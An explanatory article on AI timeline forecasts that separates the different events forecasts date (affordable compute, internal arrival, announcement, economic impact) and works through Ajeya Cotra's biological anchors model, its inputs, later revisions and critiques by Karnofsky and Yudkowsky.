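# Affordable Compute and Arrival Dates in AI Timeline Forecasts

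## What event does each kind of AI forecast put a date on?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Some forecasters work out how much computation a very capable system would need and when a developer could pay for it. Others collect guesses from large numbers of people on forecasting sites, survey researchers, or extend recent trends in what AI systems can do. Their dates range from next year to the next century, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they are dating different events. One may give the year a system becomes affordable to train, another the day its maker announces it, and another the year it shows up in economic growth, so two people who name 2030 and 2037 may still expect the same future.

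### Compute and training runs

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOP per second, which looks almost the same on the page, measures how fast a machine works.)

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, computers repeatedly pass data through the network and adjust those numbers slightly each time to improve the outputs. The compute for a run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and by the time they work. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 useful operations a second for 100 days, they perform about 9 × 10^26 operations (FLOP) in total. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took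 about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, some 350 times less. Forecasters usually measure such gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and this one is about two and a half. A developer pays for the training run once, but running the finished system takes further compute every time somebody uses it.

A compute model is a forecast that compares the compute a system would need with the compute a developer could buy each year. The best known is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and estimated when that much might "become attainable for an AI development project" (quoted by Epoch AI).

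### TAI and AGI

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra had in mind a single model that *would* have such an effect if people ran many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, wrote a lay summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, which defines TAI as AI "powerful enough" to bring about a qualitatively different future. Under either definition, a system could qualify while still unused, so the forecast is for an earlier event than AI having remade the economy.

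Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, but each forecast sets its own test for it. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a demanding one, which requires an AI to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the cloud from below and agree afterwards that they walked through it, but they can't tell exactly where they entered it.

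### What a median year means

Nobody can name the year with confidence, so a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over many years. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Its mode is the single most likely year, which can be far from the median.

Ord illustrates this with Daniel Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The probability curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, gave only a 27% chance that such a system would exist by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Most timeline forecasts are lopsided in this way, because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but can come decades later.

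Confusing the mode with the median makes forecasts appear to shift more than they did. *AI 2027* is named after a year its authors thought especially likely (the mode), but Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. By January 2026, his median had moved to December 2030. Several newspapers measured the shift from 2027 instead of 2028, which overstated it by about a year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* sets out to correct this error.

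The forecasting site Metaculus prints two dates in brackets after each median. The table in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) identifies them as the 25% and 75% points. Around the middle of 2026, a Metaculus listing showed a median of November 2030 for that question, with March 2028 and October 2036 in brackets. The forecasters collectively put half of their probability outside those two dates, so the range is narrower than an 80% interval from the same forecast would be.

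The median date also depends on the test the system must pass. The same listing had a median of September 2027 for a "weakly general" system, three years earlier than for the harder version. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that produced a median of 2047 under one definition of AGI and 2116 under another. These gaps reflect differences in how capable the system has to be. Forecasters who agree on the system can still choose different moments in its history to date.

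### One system, eight dates

Heron is a hypothetical AI system that passes everyone's test for AGI and is capable enough to transform the economy. Its dates below are made up and don't indicate how long each step would really take.

1. January 2030: the compute is affordable. At least one developer could pay for Heron's training run and would be willing to. This is the affordability date. Nobody need have ordered a chip.
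2. March 2031: the hardware is in place. The developer has the chips, a building to put them in and the electricity to run them.
3. September 2031: training ends. The run has taken six months, and Heron works. This is the arrival date, whether or not anyone outside the company knows.
4. October 2031: the developer puts Heron to work internally, mostly on its own research.
5. May 2032: the developer announces Heron to the public. This is the announcement date.
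6. November 2032: the developer releases Heron, and customers can use it.
7. June 2035: Heron is in wide deployment. Businesses in most industries rely on it for a large part of their work.
8. March 2037: statistical offices publish growth figures for 2036, the first in which Heron's effect is plain.

Developers do not always follow this order. A company may announce and release a system on the same day, or talk about it while still training it. However, companies often do use new models for their own AI research before releasing them to the public, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

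Five forecasters who were given the whole list in advance, and who agreed on every fact in it, could still give dates for advanced AI that span seven years. One who thinks in terms of compute budgets would say 2030. One who cares about what exists inside the laboratory would say 2031, and one who waits for a public announcement would say 2032. One who watches offices and factories would say 2035, and an economist would say 2037.

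Forecasters can also disagree when they give the same year. Suppose two forecasters both say 2032, but one means the affordability date and the other means the announcement. If both expect Heron's gap of 28 months between those events, the first forecaster expects the announcement in 2034, about two years later than the second does.

### Which forecast dates which event

Compute models estimate when the compute to train transformative AI (TAI) will become affordable. In a passage from the 2020 report that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra wrote that the model is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI" but the probability that some project could obtain the compute to train it with the methods of the time. Readers have often treated the output as a forecast of TAI itself. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview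 with Rob Wiblin, Ord lists forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen as a common mistake.

Many newer forecasts date the arrival of an AI ability inside a company. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) estimated when the leading developer would "internally develop" a superhuman coder, which puts the event at the third step, before any release. In the same group's most recent forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues judged that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their test for such a researcher is roughly whether a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Neither milestone requires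 a product on sale or a change in national income.

Outsiders may have trouble telling whether such a forecast came true. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that they might have to wait for enough public evidence if developers do not quickly deploy their most powerful systems externally.

Crowd questions need an event that outsiders can check. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, reproduces the rules, under which the date is the first day that the system and its capabilities are publicly described. For Heron, that day is in May 2032, eight months after the system first worked.

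Under growth-based definitions, AI becomes transformative only once output grows much faster than before, so the date depends on how quickly businesses, workers and regulators adapt as well as on the technology. Metaculus forecasters treat AGI and its economic effects as separate events. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.41% a year. That is more than double the roughly 3% of recent decades but far from an overnight transformation, and the lower bracket, 3.38%, is close to ordinary growth. Only 35 people had answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for the AGI date, so the figure is weak evidence of what the larger crowd believes.

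In the interview with Wiblin, Ord gives a reason to expect AI's effects to lag behind its abilities. Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who has never held a job. Running a large company takes tacit knowledge, relationships and experience of rare events, some of which can only be acquired over time. Ord guesses that a superintelligence could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to become competent in senior jobs, depending on the job.

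| Kind of forecast | Event it dates | Year it would give for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Compute model | A developer could and would pay for the training compute | 2030 |
| Forecast of ability inside a developer | The system is trained and works | 2031 |
| Crowd question about AGI | The public learns of the system and what it can do | 2032 |
| Growth-based definition of TAI | Growth statistics show the effect | 2037 |

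### Lags, including negative ones

A lag is the time between two of these dates. Heron's lag from affordability to arrival is 20 months, and its lag from arrival to announcement is eight months. In real forecasts, each date and each lag is a distribution, so adding the median lag to the median affordability date gives only a rough median for arrival. When both distributions have long right tails, the true median is usually somewhat later than the sum.

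A lag can also be negative if the system arrives before the affordability date. Suppose a compute model is based on one known way of training Heron and gives January 2030 as the earliest date any developer can afford it. In 2027 a small team discovers a method that needs a hundredth of the compute, pays for a run out of its existing budget, and has a working system by January 2028. The lag is then minus two years, because the model's date was for a more expensive run than the one the team carried out.

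Cotra expected errors in both directions. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's warning in the report that the model probably overstates the chance of TAI for a date as near as 2025, since datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could delay a project after the compute became affordable. The model probably understates the chance for a date as distant as 2075, because researchers may well have found an entirely different path by then. On that reasoning, a positive lag is the safer guess when affordability is a few years off, and a negative one becomes more plausible the longer researchers have to look for a cheaper method.

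## How does a compute model decide when a training run becomes affordable?

The two quantities in a compute model move towards each other over time. The compute that a very capable system would need falls as researchers find better algorithms, and the compute that a developer could buy rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated both for a transformative model. In that calculation, a training run is affordable in year Y if

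R ÷ A(Y) ≤ P(Y) × S(Y)

R is the compute needed to train the system with 2020 algorithms. A(Y) is the factor by which algorithms have improved since then, so if A(Y) is 10, a developer can get the same result with a tenth of the compute. P(Y) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and S(Y) is the most any developer would spend on compute for one training run. Suppose training a system would have taken 10^30 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, algorithms have since improved tenfold, a dollar buys 10^19 FLOP, and some company would spend $10 billion. The training run now needs 10^29 FLOP, which is exactly what $10 billion buys, so it has just become affordable.

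Cotra could extend past trends to forecast prices, algorithms and spending. She had no past trend for the compute required to train a transformative system, since nobody had trained one, and she spends most of the report estimating it.

### Six estimates of the requirement

Cotra started from the human brain, the one known example of general intelligence, and asked how much computing it took to produce one. The question has several reasonable answers, which Cotra calls biological anchors.

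The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one human brain performs as a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this figure a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need far more data than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 human lifetimes of text.

The evolution anchor counts the activity of all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra put their combined rate at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP per second. Over roughly a billion years, that adds up to 10^41 FLOP.

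Three neural network anchors hold most of the weight. They start from the speed of the brain instead of its history. Cotra guessed that a transformative model would perform about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the estimate for the brain. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second.) A neural network of that kind would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training compute is then

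training FLOP = F × H × D

where F is the FLOP per subjective second, D is the number of data points and H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience that makes up one data point. H is short if trainers can tell almost at once whether a small change to the model helped, as when it predicts the next word of a text. It is long if they have to wait for the outcome of a months-long project. D comes from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier training runs, in which the number of data points grows roughly with the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. For a model this large it is about 10^13.

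With a horizon of 32 subjective seconds, the product is 10^16 × 32 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra multiplied probability distributions instead of single numbers and got a median of about 10^31 FLOP. Changing the horizon from 32 seconds to a year multiplies the requirement by about a million. Cotra called horizon length "my biggest source of uncertainty".

The genome anchor assumes a model that runs at the speed of the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Each data point lasts between one and 32 subjective years, because a set of genes took that long to succeed or fail under natural selection. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design anything so compact, but thought the genome might indicate how much of the training would need long horizons.

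| Anchor | Central requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (median 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (median 8.8 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (median 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | higher still | 10% |

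These figures come from Cotra's text, and published summaries differ. Epoch AI's illustrated guide to the report swaps two of the weights, putting 15% on the short horizon and 20% on the long one. This moves five percentage points of probability to an anchor that requires ten million times as much compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

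The lifetime anchor's central value is 10^28 in the table, not 10^27, because Cotra also adjusted for evidence from existing systems. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if so little compute were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it or at least made a lot of money while working toward it. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and barely changed the others. For the last row of the table, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

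### Prices, algorithms and budgets

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years until it leveled off after growing by about six orders of magnitude. Prices had improved more slowly between 2008 and 2018 than in earlier decades, but Cotra did not want to project one slow decade over several future ones. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares Cotra's inputs with those of a 2022 forecasting tournament, collects Cotra's own warnings about these inputs. Cotra considered the hardware price forecasts the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", since industry specialists publish detailed projections that Cotra's report did not use.

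Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every two to three and a half years. The pace and limit differ by anchor, since a requirement that is already low has less room to fall. The main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition networks and found that the compute needed to match the best network of 2012 had halved about every 16 months. Cotra used a longer interval because researchers had worked directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could yet work directly on a transformative task. Cotra had also spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

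The spending forecast has three stages:

- From 2020 to 2025, the cost of the largest run rises to $1 billion, doubling about every six months.
- From 2025 to 2040, it rises to $100 billion. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion each in cash, and Cotra thought they could borrow several hundred billion more for a project this lucrative. The whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the final run, which leaves about $100 billion for the run itself.
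- Eventually it reaches a ceiling of 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. Cotra compared this with the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of a year's US output spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, at 3.6% over its four peak years.

For the middle stage, Cotra's text gives a doubling time of about two years, while Hadshar's comparison uses 2.5 years. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years.

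### A crossing worked by hand

This example uses the medium-horizon anchor because it has the largest weight. Its central requirement is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the requirement halves every 2.5 years, as does the price of computing. Spending follows Cotra's path to $100 billion in 2040, then keeps growing at the same rate until it reaches the ceiling, which is based on a US economy that starts at about $21 trillion in 2020.

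| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget for a run | Compute it buys (FLOP) | Compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 | 7.5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $22 billion | 1.4 × 10^29 | 4.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $100 billion | 2.6 × 10^30 | 1.2 × 10^32 |
| 2045 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 | 2.9 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the developer needs about 19 million times as much compute as it can buy. By 2040 it needs 46 times as much, and in 2045 its budget covers the run for the first time, which makes 2045 the affordability date for this anchor's central value. If the requirement halves every two years, the date is 2043, and if it halves every three and a half years, the date is 2049.

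Cotra's spreadsheet uses smooth curves that flatten as they approach their limits, so its crossings tend to come somewhat later than these.

Alexander recounts an objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist, who saw the whole model as little more than the assumption that Moore's Law (the long-running trend of ever denser and cheaper chips) will continue. In this example, if FLOP per dollar stops improving in 2025 and nothing else changes, the crossing moves from 2045 to 2062. Stopping algorithmic progress in 2025 has the same effect, because the two improve at the same pace in the example. The date depends heavily on both trends, and Cotra had studied neither closely.

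### From six anchors to one curve

With the same settings, the central value of the lifetime anchor becomes affordable in 2028, that of the short-horizon anchor in 2036, the genome anchor in 2042, the long-horizon anchor in 2059, and the evolution anchor in 2070 or later.

For each year, Cotra's model calculates the share of each anchor's distribution that the budget covers, multiplies it by the anchor's weight and adds up the results. Each distribution covers many orders of magnitude, and when the budget reaches the median there is still an even chance that the true requirement is higher. In the year the budget reaches the medium-horizon anchor's median, that anchor contributes 15 of its 30 percentage points. The three anchors with lower compute requirements add at most 35 points between them, and the long-horizon anchor adds a few from the low end of its distribution, so the total is close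 to 50%. Adding each anchor's full weight as soon as its median became affordable would wrongly give 65% by 2050.

The resulting probability that the compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% or 47% by 2050 (Hadshar and Epoch AI round it differently) and 78% by 2100. It passes 10% in 2031, and the median is 2052. The lifetime anchor can contribute at most five of the eight percentage points for 2030. The rest must come from the low ends of the other anchors' ranges, chiefly that of the short-horizon anchor. The probability cannot pass 90%, because Cotra reserved 10% for compute requirements beyond any anchor.

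According to Alexander, the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the middle anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. The anchors that require far less or far more compute roughly balance each other. They matter much more at the early and late ends of the curve, so the estimated chance that a training run will be affordable by 2030 depends on which horizon lengths one considers plausible.

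The curve is also narrower than it should be, because Cotra gives the compute requirement a full distribution but assumes a single path each for the price of compute and the size of budgets. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that this made the model overconfident, in a comment that Alexander quotes. The 8% for 2030 therefore accounts for uncertainty about how much compute the system needs, but almost entirely leaves out the possibility that algorithms improve three times as fast as Cotra expected.

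### What "affordable" leaves out

The formula has four terms that cover money and arithmetic, but it has no separate terms for several things that take time between a budget and a working system.

A company can have the money for a training run years before anyone can supply the chips. Cotra calculated FLOP per dollar from the price of renting a chip, about $1 an hour for Nvidia's V100. That price includes a share of the building and electricity costs, but a developer can rent chips only if someone has already built the data centre and connected it to the grid. At $1 an hour, the 2045 budget of $440 billion would rent 440 billion chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, the developer would need more than 180 million chips running at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates OpenAI's computing capacity at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a later Nvidia chip.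 World spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a sharp acceleration in compute production would require dramatic economic changes.

The formula doesn't account for how long training takes, whether a month or ten years, because a thousand chips for one hour cost the same to rent as one chip for a thousand hours. Cotra noticed that this is a problem for long horizons. A model that learns from year-long experiences would have to run far faster than human speed, or training would take too long to be practical.

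When judging each anchor, Cotra assumed that developers had "access to the requisite data and environments". An environment is a simulated setting, such as a game or a virtual office, in which a model can practise. If a transformative model has to learn from millions of long projects, someone must first build environments where it can attempt them.

**Staff and experiments.** The budget allows for some of the cost of staff and experiments, since Cotra expected a whole project to cost two to ten times as much as its final training run. This covers salaries and smaller trial runs, but not the months or years they take. The compute requirement does include some research time, because it assumes that people start with the knowledge of 2020 and spend roughly two to five years working on the problem.

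The formula does not include safety tests, repairs to a faulty model or preparation for release. Cotra's spending forecasts give the date when a training run of a given size finishes, and Cotra expected a "non-trivial delay" before the results were published.

### How the inputs have fared

In 2022 Cotra corrected the starting price of compute, which had been based on the V100. By 2020 the A100 was already replacing that chip, and it was two to three times as powerful per dollar. Large companies also paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers had learned to keep their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. Together these changes raise the 2020 estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4), and the 2025 forecast from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18.

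In the worked example, correcting a tenfold error moves the crossing only from 2045 to 2042. The gap between budget and requirement shrinks by a factor of more than two every year, so a factor of ten shifts the crossing by about three years. An error in a growth rate shifts it much more, because the error compounds.

Cotra's original price and spending forecasts together implied that the largest training run in 2025 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. The forecast was about right, though perhaps partly by luck. By 2022 Cotra thought the price forecast had been far too pessimistic and a billion-dollar run by 2025 was somewhat less likely than before, and these errors shift the compute forecast in opposite directions.

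Cotra and Tom Davidson both greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. Forecasters often combine hardware and software progress in a single measure, effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. In 2025 John Crox compared the rates in Davidson's model, which came after Cotra's, with newer measurements from Epoch AI, and Alexander applies the comparison to Cotra as well. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and on the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to improve about 30% a year, and Epoch AI measured a threefold improvement.

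The forecast figure of 3.6 is less reliable than the measured figure of 10.7. Alexander also uses 3.6 for the growth that Epoch AI found in physical compute alone, and multiplies it by 3.0 to get 10.7, allowing for rounding. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4 a year, and Crox put the original growth rate in Davidson's model at about 2.5. Cotra's forecast growth was much faster before 2025 because it had spending doubling every six months. Over the longer run, the forecasts probably underestimated growth by more than the comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 suggests.

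Alexander traces the error to the image-recognition study. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple savings, and hard ones. Recognising images as well as a 2012 network was an easy task by then. Cotra's decision to slow the rate further accounts for less than a third of the error, because even the unadjusted rate, a halving every 16 months, is an improvement of only 68% a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes the yearly threefold fall in development cost to better data as well as new training techniques, so that figure doesn't measure algorithms alone either. The distinction matters little for an affordability date, because both reduce the compute a developer has to buy.

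If algorithms in the worked example improve threefold each year and nothing else changes, the crossing moves from 2045 to 2033. By then algorithms would have improved more than a millionfold since 2020. Cotra allowed at most a 100,000-fold improvement for any anchor, and with that limit the crossing comes in 2037.

Crox recalculated the date with Davidson's model, in which AI speeds up its own development and the date is for AI that could automate the whole economy. Crox changed two inputs. Faster growth in effective compute moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, and cutting the training requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms, moved it to late 2028. After allowing for slower and faster scenarios, Crox got an average of 2030. Crox inferred the lower requirement from a rough judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the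 work of AI research, within a range of 1% to 10%. Alexander takes the 2030 result as a sign that the growth rates were the main error, but better measurements of growth explain five or six years of the revision. The rest depends on an estimate of the training requirement that is nearly as hard to check as Cotra's anchors were.

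## How did Ajeya Cotra get from affordable compute to the arrival of transformative AI?

Cotra's calculation gives 2052 as the median year in which some developer could pay for the compute to train a transformative model. Her median for transformative AI (TAI) itself was 2050, which she reached through an informal argument about what the calculation leaves out.

### Affordable compute as a proxy

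In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Cotra said she used the affordability date "as the proxy for when transformative AI would occur". She explained that it was something concrete that could have a median, and that there were reasons to expect transformative AI both before and after that date.

The proxy leaves out the time it takes to build the model once a developer has enough money. It also leaves out the time before people use the finished model, which changes little until they do. Cotra told Filan that TAI should make economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Since her model could count as transformative before anyone uses it, growth might not speed up until years after the model first works.

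Summaries of the report can present Cotra's probabilities that enough compute will be affordable as probabilities that TAI will arrive. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* quotes her question about compute, but its table of results labels her percentages as the probability of TAI before 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar's summary keeps the original meaning.

### Delays and cheaper routes

Cotra lowered her near-term probability of transformative AI to allow for delays. She thought a few years was too little time to gather the data, test the system and satisfy regulators, even if the compute was affordable.

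The calculation also assumes that nothing from outside halts AI research. A forum commenter later told Cotra that this could be the most important omission. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are easy for governments to control, and governments already restrict nuclear power and human cloning. The commenter argued that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every forecast that assumed no such delay will look bad in hindsight.

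Her long-term correction raises the chance, because the calculation follows only one route, the training of a single very large model. She argued that by the time a developer can afford this route, somebody could plausibly have built TAI "through that route or any cheaper route". Several specialised models might together transform the economy, for example, or researchers might find a method that has little in common with today's machine learning. If the single-model route works at all, then for any year Y

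P(some route is affordable by Y) ≥ P(the single-model route is affordable by Y)

The gap between the two sides grows with time, because researchers have longer to look.

The inequality only covers what developers can afford, so it can hold even if no one has built the system. A cheaper method also needs data, testing and perhaps a regulator's approval. Cotra therefore has to allow separately for shortcuts and for delays.

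### Why the median moved by only two years

On its own, the argument about cheaper routes implies that every probability in the model is too low. Some of the report's technical advisers were fairly confident of this, partly because they gave more weight to the anchors with low compute requirements. Cotra was less sure because her weights already partly allowed for other routes. For each anchor, she had assumed that many unknown methods would work at about that level of difficulty. According to Karnofsky, she also adjusted towards later dates because such a large claim carries a burden of proof.

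Cotra treated the output as a "rough central estimate" of when TAI would arrive. She admitted that she was combining many considerations in her head and that a more principled analysis would handle them separately, but she guessed that they roughly cancelled out near the median. She then rounded 2052 to 2050. Epoch AI explains that a round number avoids suggesting too much precision. The two-year difference comes from this rounding, not from a prediction that TAI would arrive before anyone could afford to train it.

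A small example shows how much the corrections can change a forecast without moving its median. The affordability figures below are Cotra's, but the other two inputs are invented. One is the chance that somebody has found a cheaper route to TAI by a given year, treated as independent of the affordability figure. The other is the chance that testing, regulation or missing data is still delaying TAI even though some route is affordable.

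| Year | Compute affordable | Cheaper route found | Something else holds it up | TAI has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 8% | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| 2050 | 47% | 20% | 20% | 46% |
| 2100 | 78% | 50% | 5% | 85% |

For 2050, the chance that at least one route is affordable is 1 − 0.53 × 0.80, or about 58%. A one-in-five chance that something else holds up the project reduces this to 46%, almost exactly the original figure. The corrections therefore barely change the median, but they halve the probability for 2030 and lower the probability that TAI does not arrive this century from 22% to 15%.

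Cotra gave 2025 as an example of a year when delays dominate and 2075 as one when shortcuts do, but she did not calculate when the two balance. By the same reasoning, they could balance in 2040 or 2065. One early reviewer accepted her compute calculation but gave more weight to the obstacles, and would have moved the median to 2055 or 2060.

### How large the corrections are

Cotra told Filan in 2021 that these outside considerations added a lot of uncertainty, but less than the model already contained. Her estimates of the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

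Comparing the two requires converting orders of magnitude into years. Cotra's growth rates after 2025 combine to a factor of about 2.4 a year, so effective compute takes about 2.6 years to grow by an order of magnitude. At those rates, a five-year delay has about the same effect as raising the requirement by two orders of magnitude, which is small compared with 22 orders of magnitude. Changes to the model's inputs had much larger effects. Cotra thought plausible choices could put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080, which Hadshar treats as roughly a 90% confidence interval.

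Cotra's judgement is weaker if compute grows faster. At the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Astral Codex Ten reports, compute grows by an order of magnitude in about a year, so a five-year delay has the same effect as five orders of magnitude of compute. Regulatory delays don't get shorter when chips get cheaper. Such rapid growth can't last for decades, but while it lasts, delays outside the model account for much more of the uncertainty about when TAI arrives.

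The early end of the distribution also mattered most to Open Philanthropy, which employed Cotra. She told Filan that its most important threshold was whether TAI was reasonably likely within 10 to 20 years, and that Open Philanthropy had suspected a chance of at least 10% by 2036. If TAI had looked implausible for the next 30 years, it would have cared more about slow projects, such as work with high school students, and talked less about AI. In 2020, Cotra estimated about a 15% chance of TAI by 2036. Since the model gives a 10% chance of affordable compute by 2031, a uniform five-year delay between affordable compute and TAI would cut the 2036 figure to about 10%. A ten-year delay would cut it to below 10%.

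### The date as a soft upper bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the calculation. He agrees that it treats compute as the only major obstacle and that this is probably wrong. Cotra's model can't identify the most likely year because it leaves out factors that are almost certain to matter, whereas climate models produce a best guess because they include every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature.

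Karnofsky expected TAI to arrive without anyone carrying out the single training run whose affordability date the model estimates. He thought narrow AI systems would become useful and attract money and attention, their use would produce more training data, and they would gradually take on broader work. Eventually, some combination of systems would automate enough of science and technology to be transformative.

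It can still be a soft upper bound, meaning a date by which it would be surprising if TAI had not arrived. The model assumes a very wasteful method. If developers can afford even that, and have had decades to improve on it, they have probably found some way to build TAI. The bound is soft because the wasteful method might not work, or some other obstacle might last longer than expected.

Karnofsky turned this into probabilities, and gave the range within which other people's answers seemed reasonable.

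| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range that seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% |
| 2100 | 67% | 33–90% |

Karnofsky's median for TAI is eight years after Cotra's median for affordable compute, but most of that gap doesn't come from an estimate of how long the system would take to build. Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060, which on most topics would mean a probability of 60–65%, but lowered this to 50% because of the burden of proof. Karnofsky's figure for 2100 is also below the model's 78% for affordable compute, although the argument about cheaper routes should raise it. In these figures, general caution outweighs both of Cotra's corrections.

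On this reading, a median around 2050 is an upper bound, so it does not contradict a crowd forecast of 2030. Karnofsky made this point in a reply to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He said that nothing in Cotra's report should change the mind of someone who expects TAI soon for reasons unrelated to the brain.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected even the soft upper bound, arguing that nobody knows what a given amount of compute will produce. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently.

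Yudkowsky argues that the compute a system needs depends on what its builders know. Forecasters can plot the available compute, but they can't plot future knowledge or how much compute each advance would save. A winning entry in the 2007 Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. The team had no standard way to improve a single model by giving it more compute. On this view, spending more on compute at that time would have produced very little intelligence, regardless of any estimate based on the brain.

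Yudkowsky thought the term for better algorithms in Cotra's formula couldn't represent such changes. If algorithms simply became twice as efficient every two or three years, they would have improved about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Methods from 2006 should then have been able to match any AI result of 2021 with 50 times the compute, but Yudkowsky didn't believe they could.

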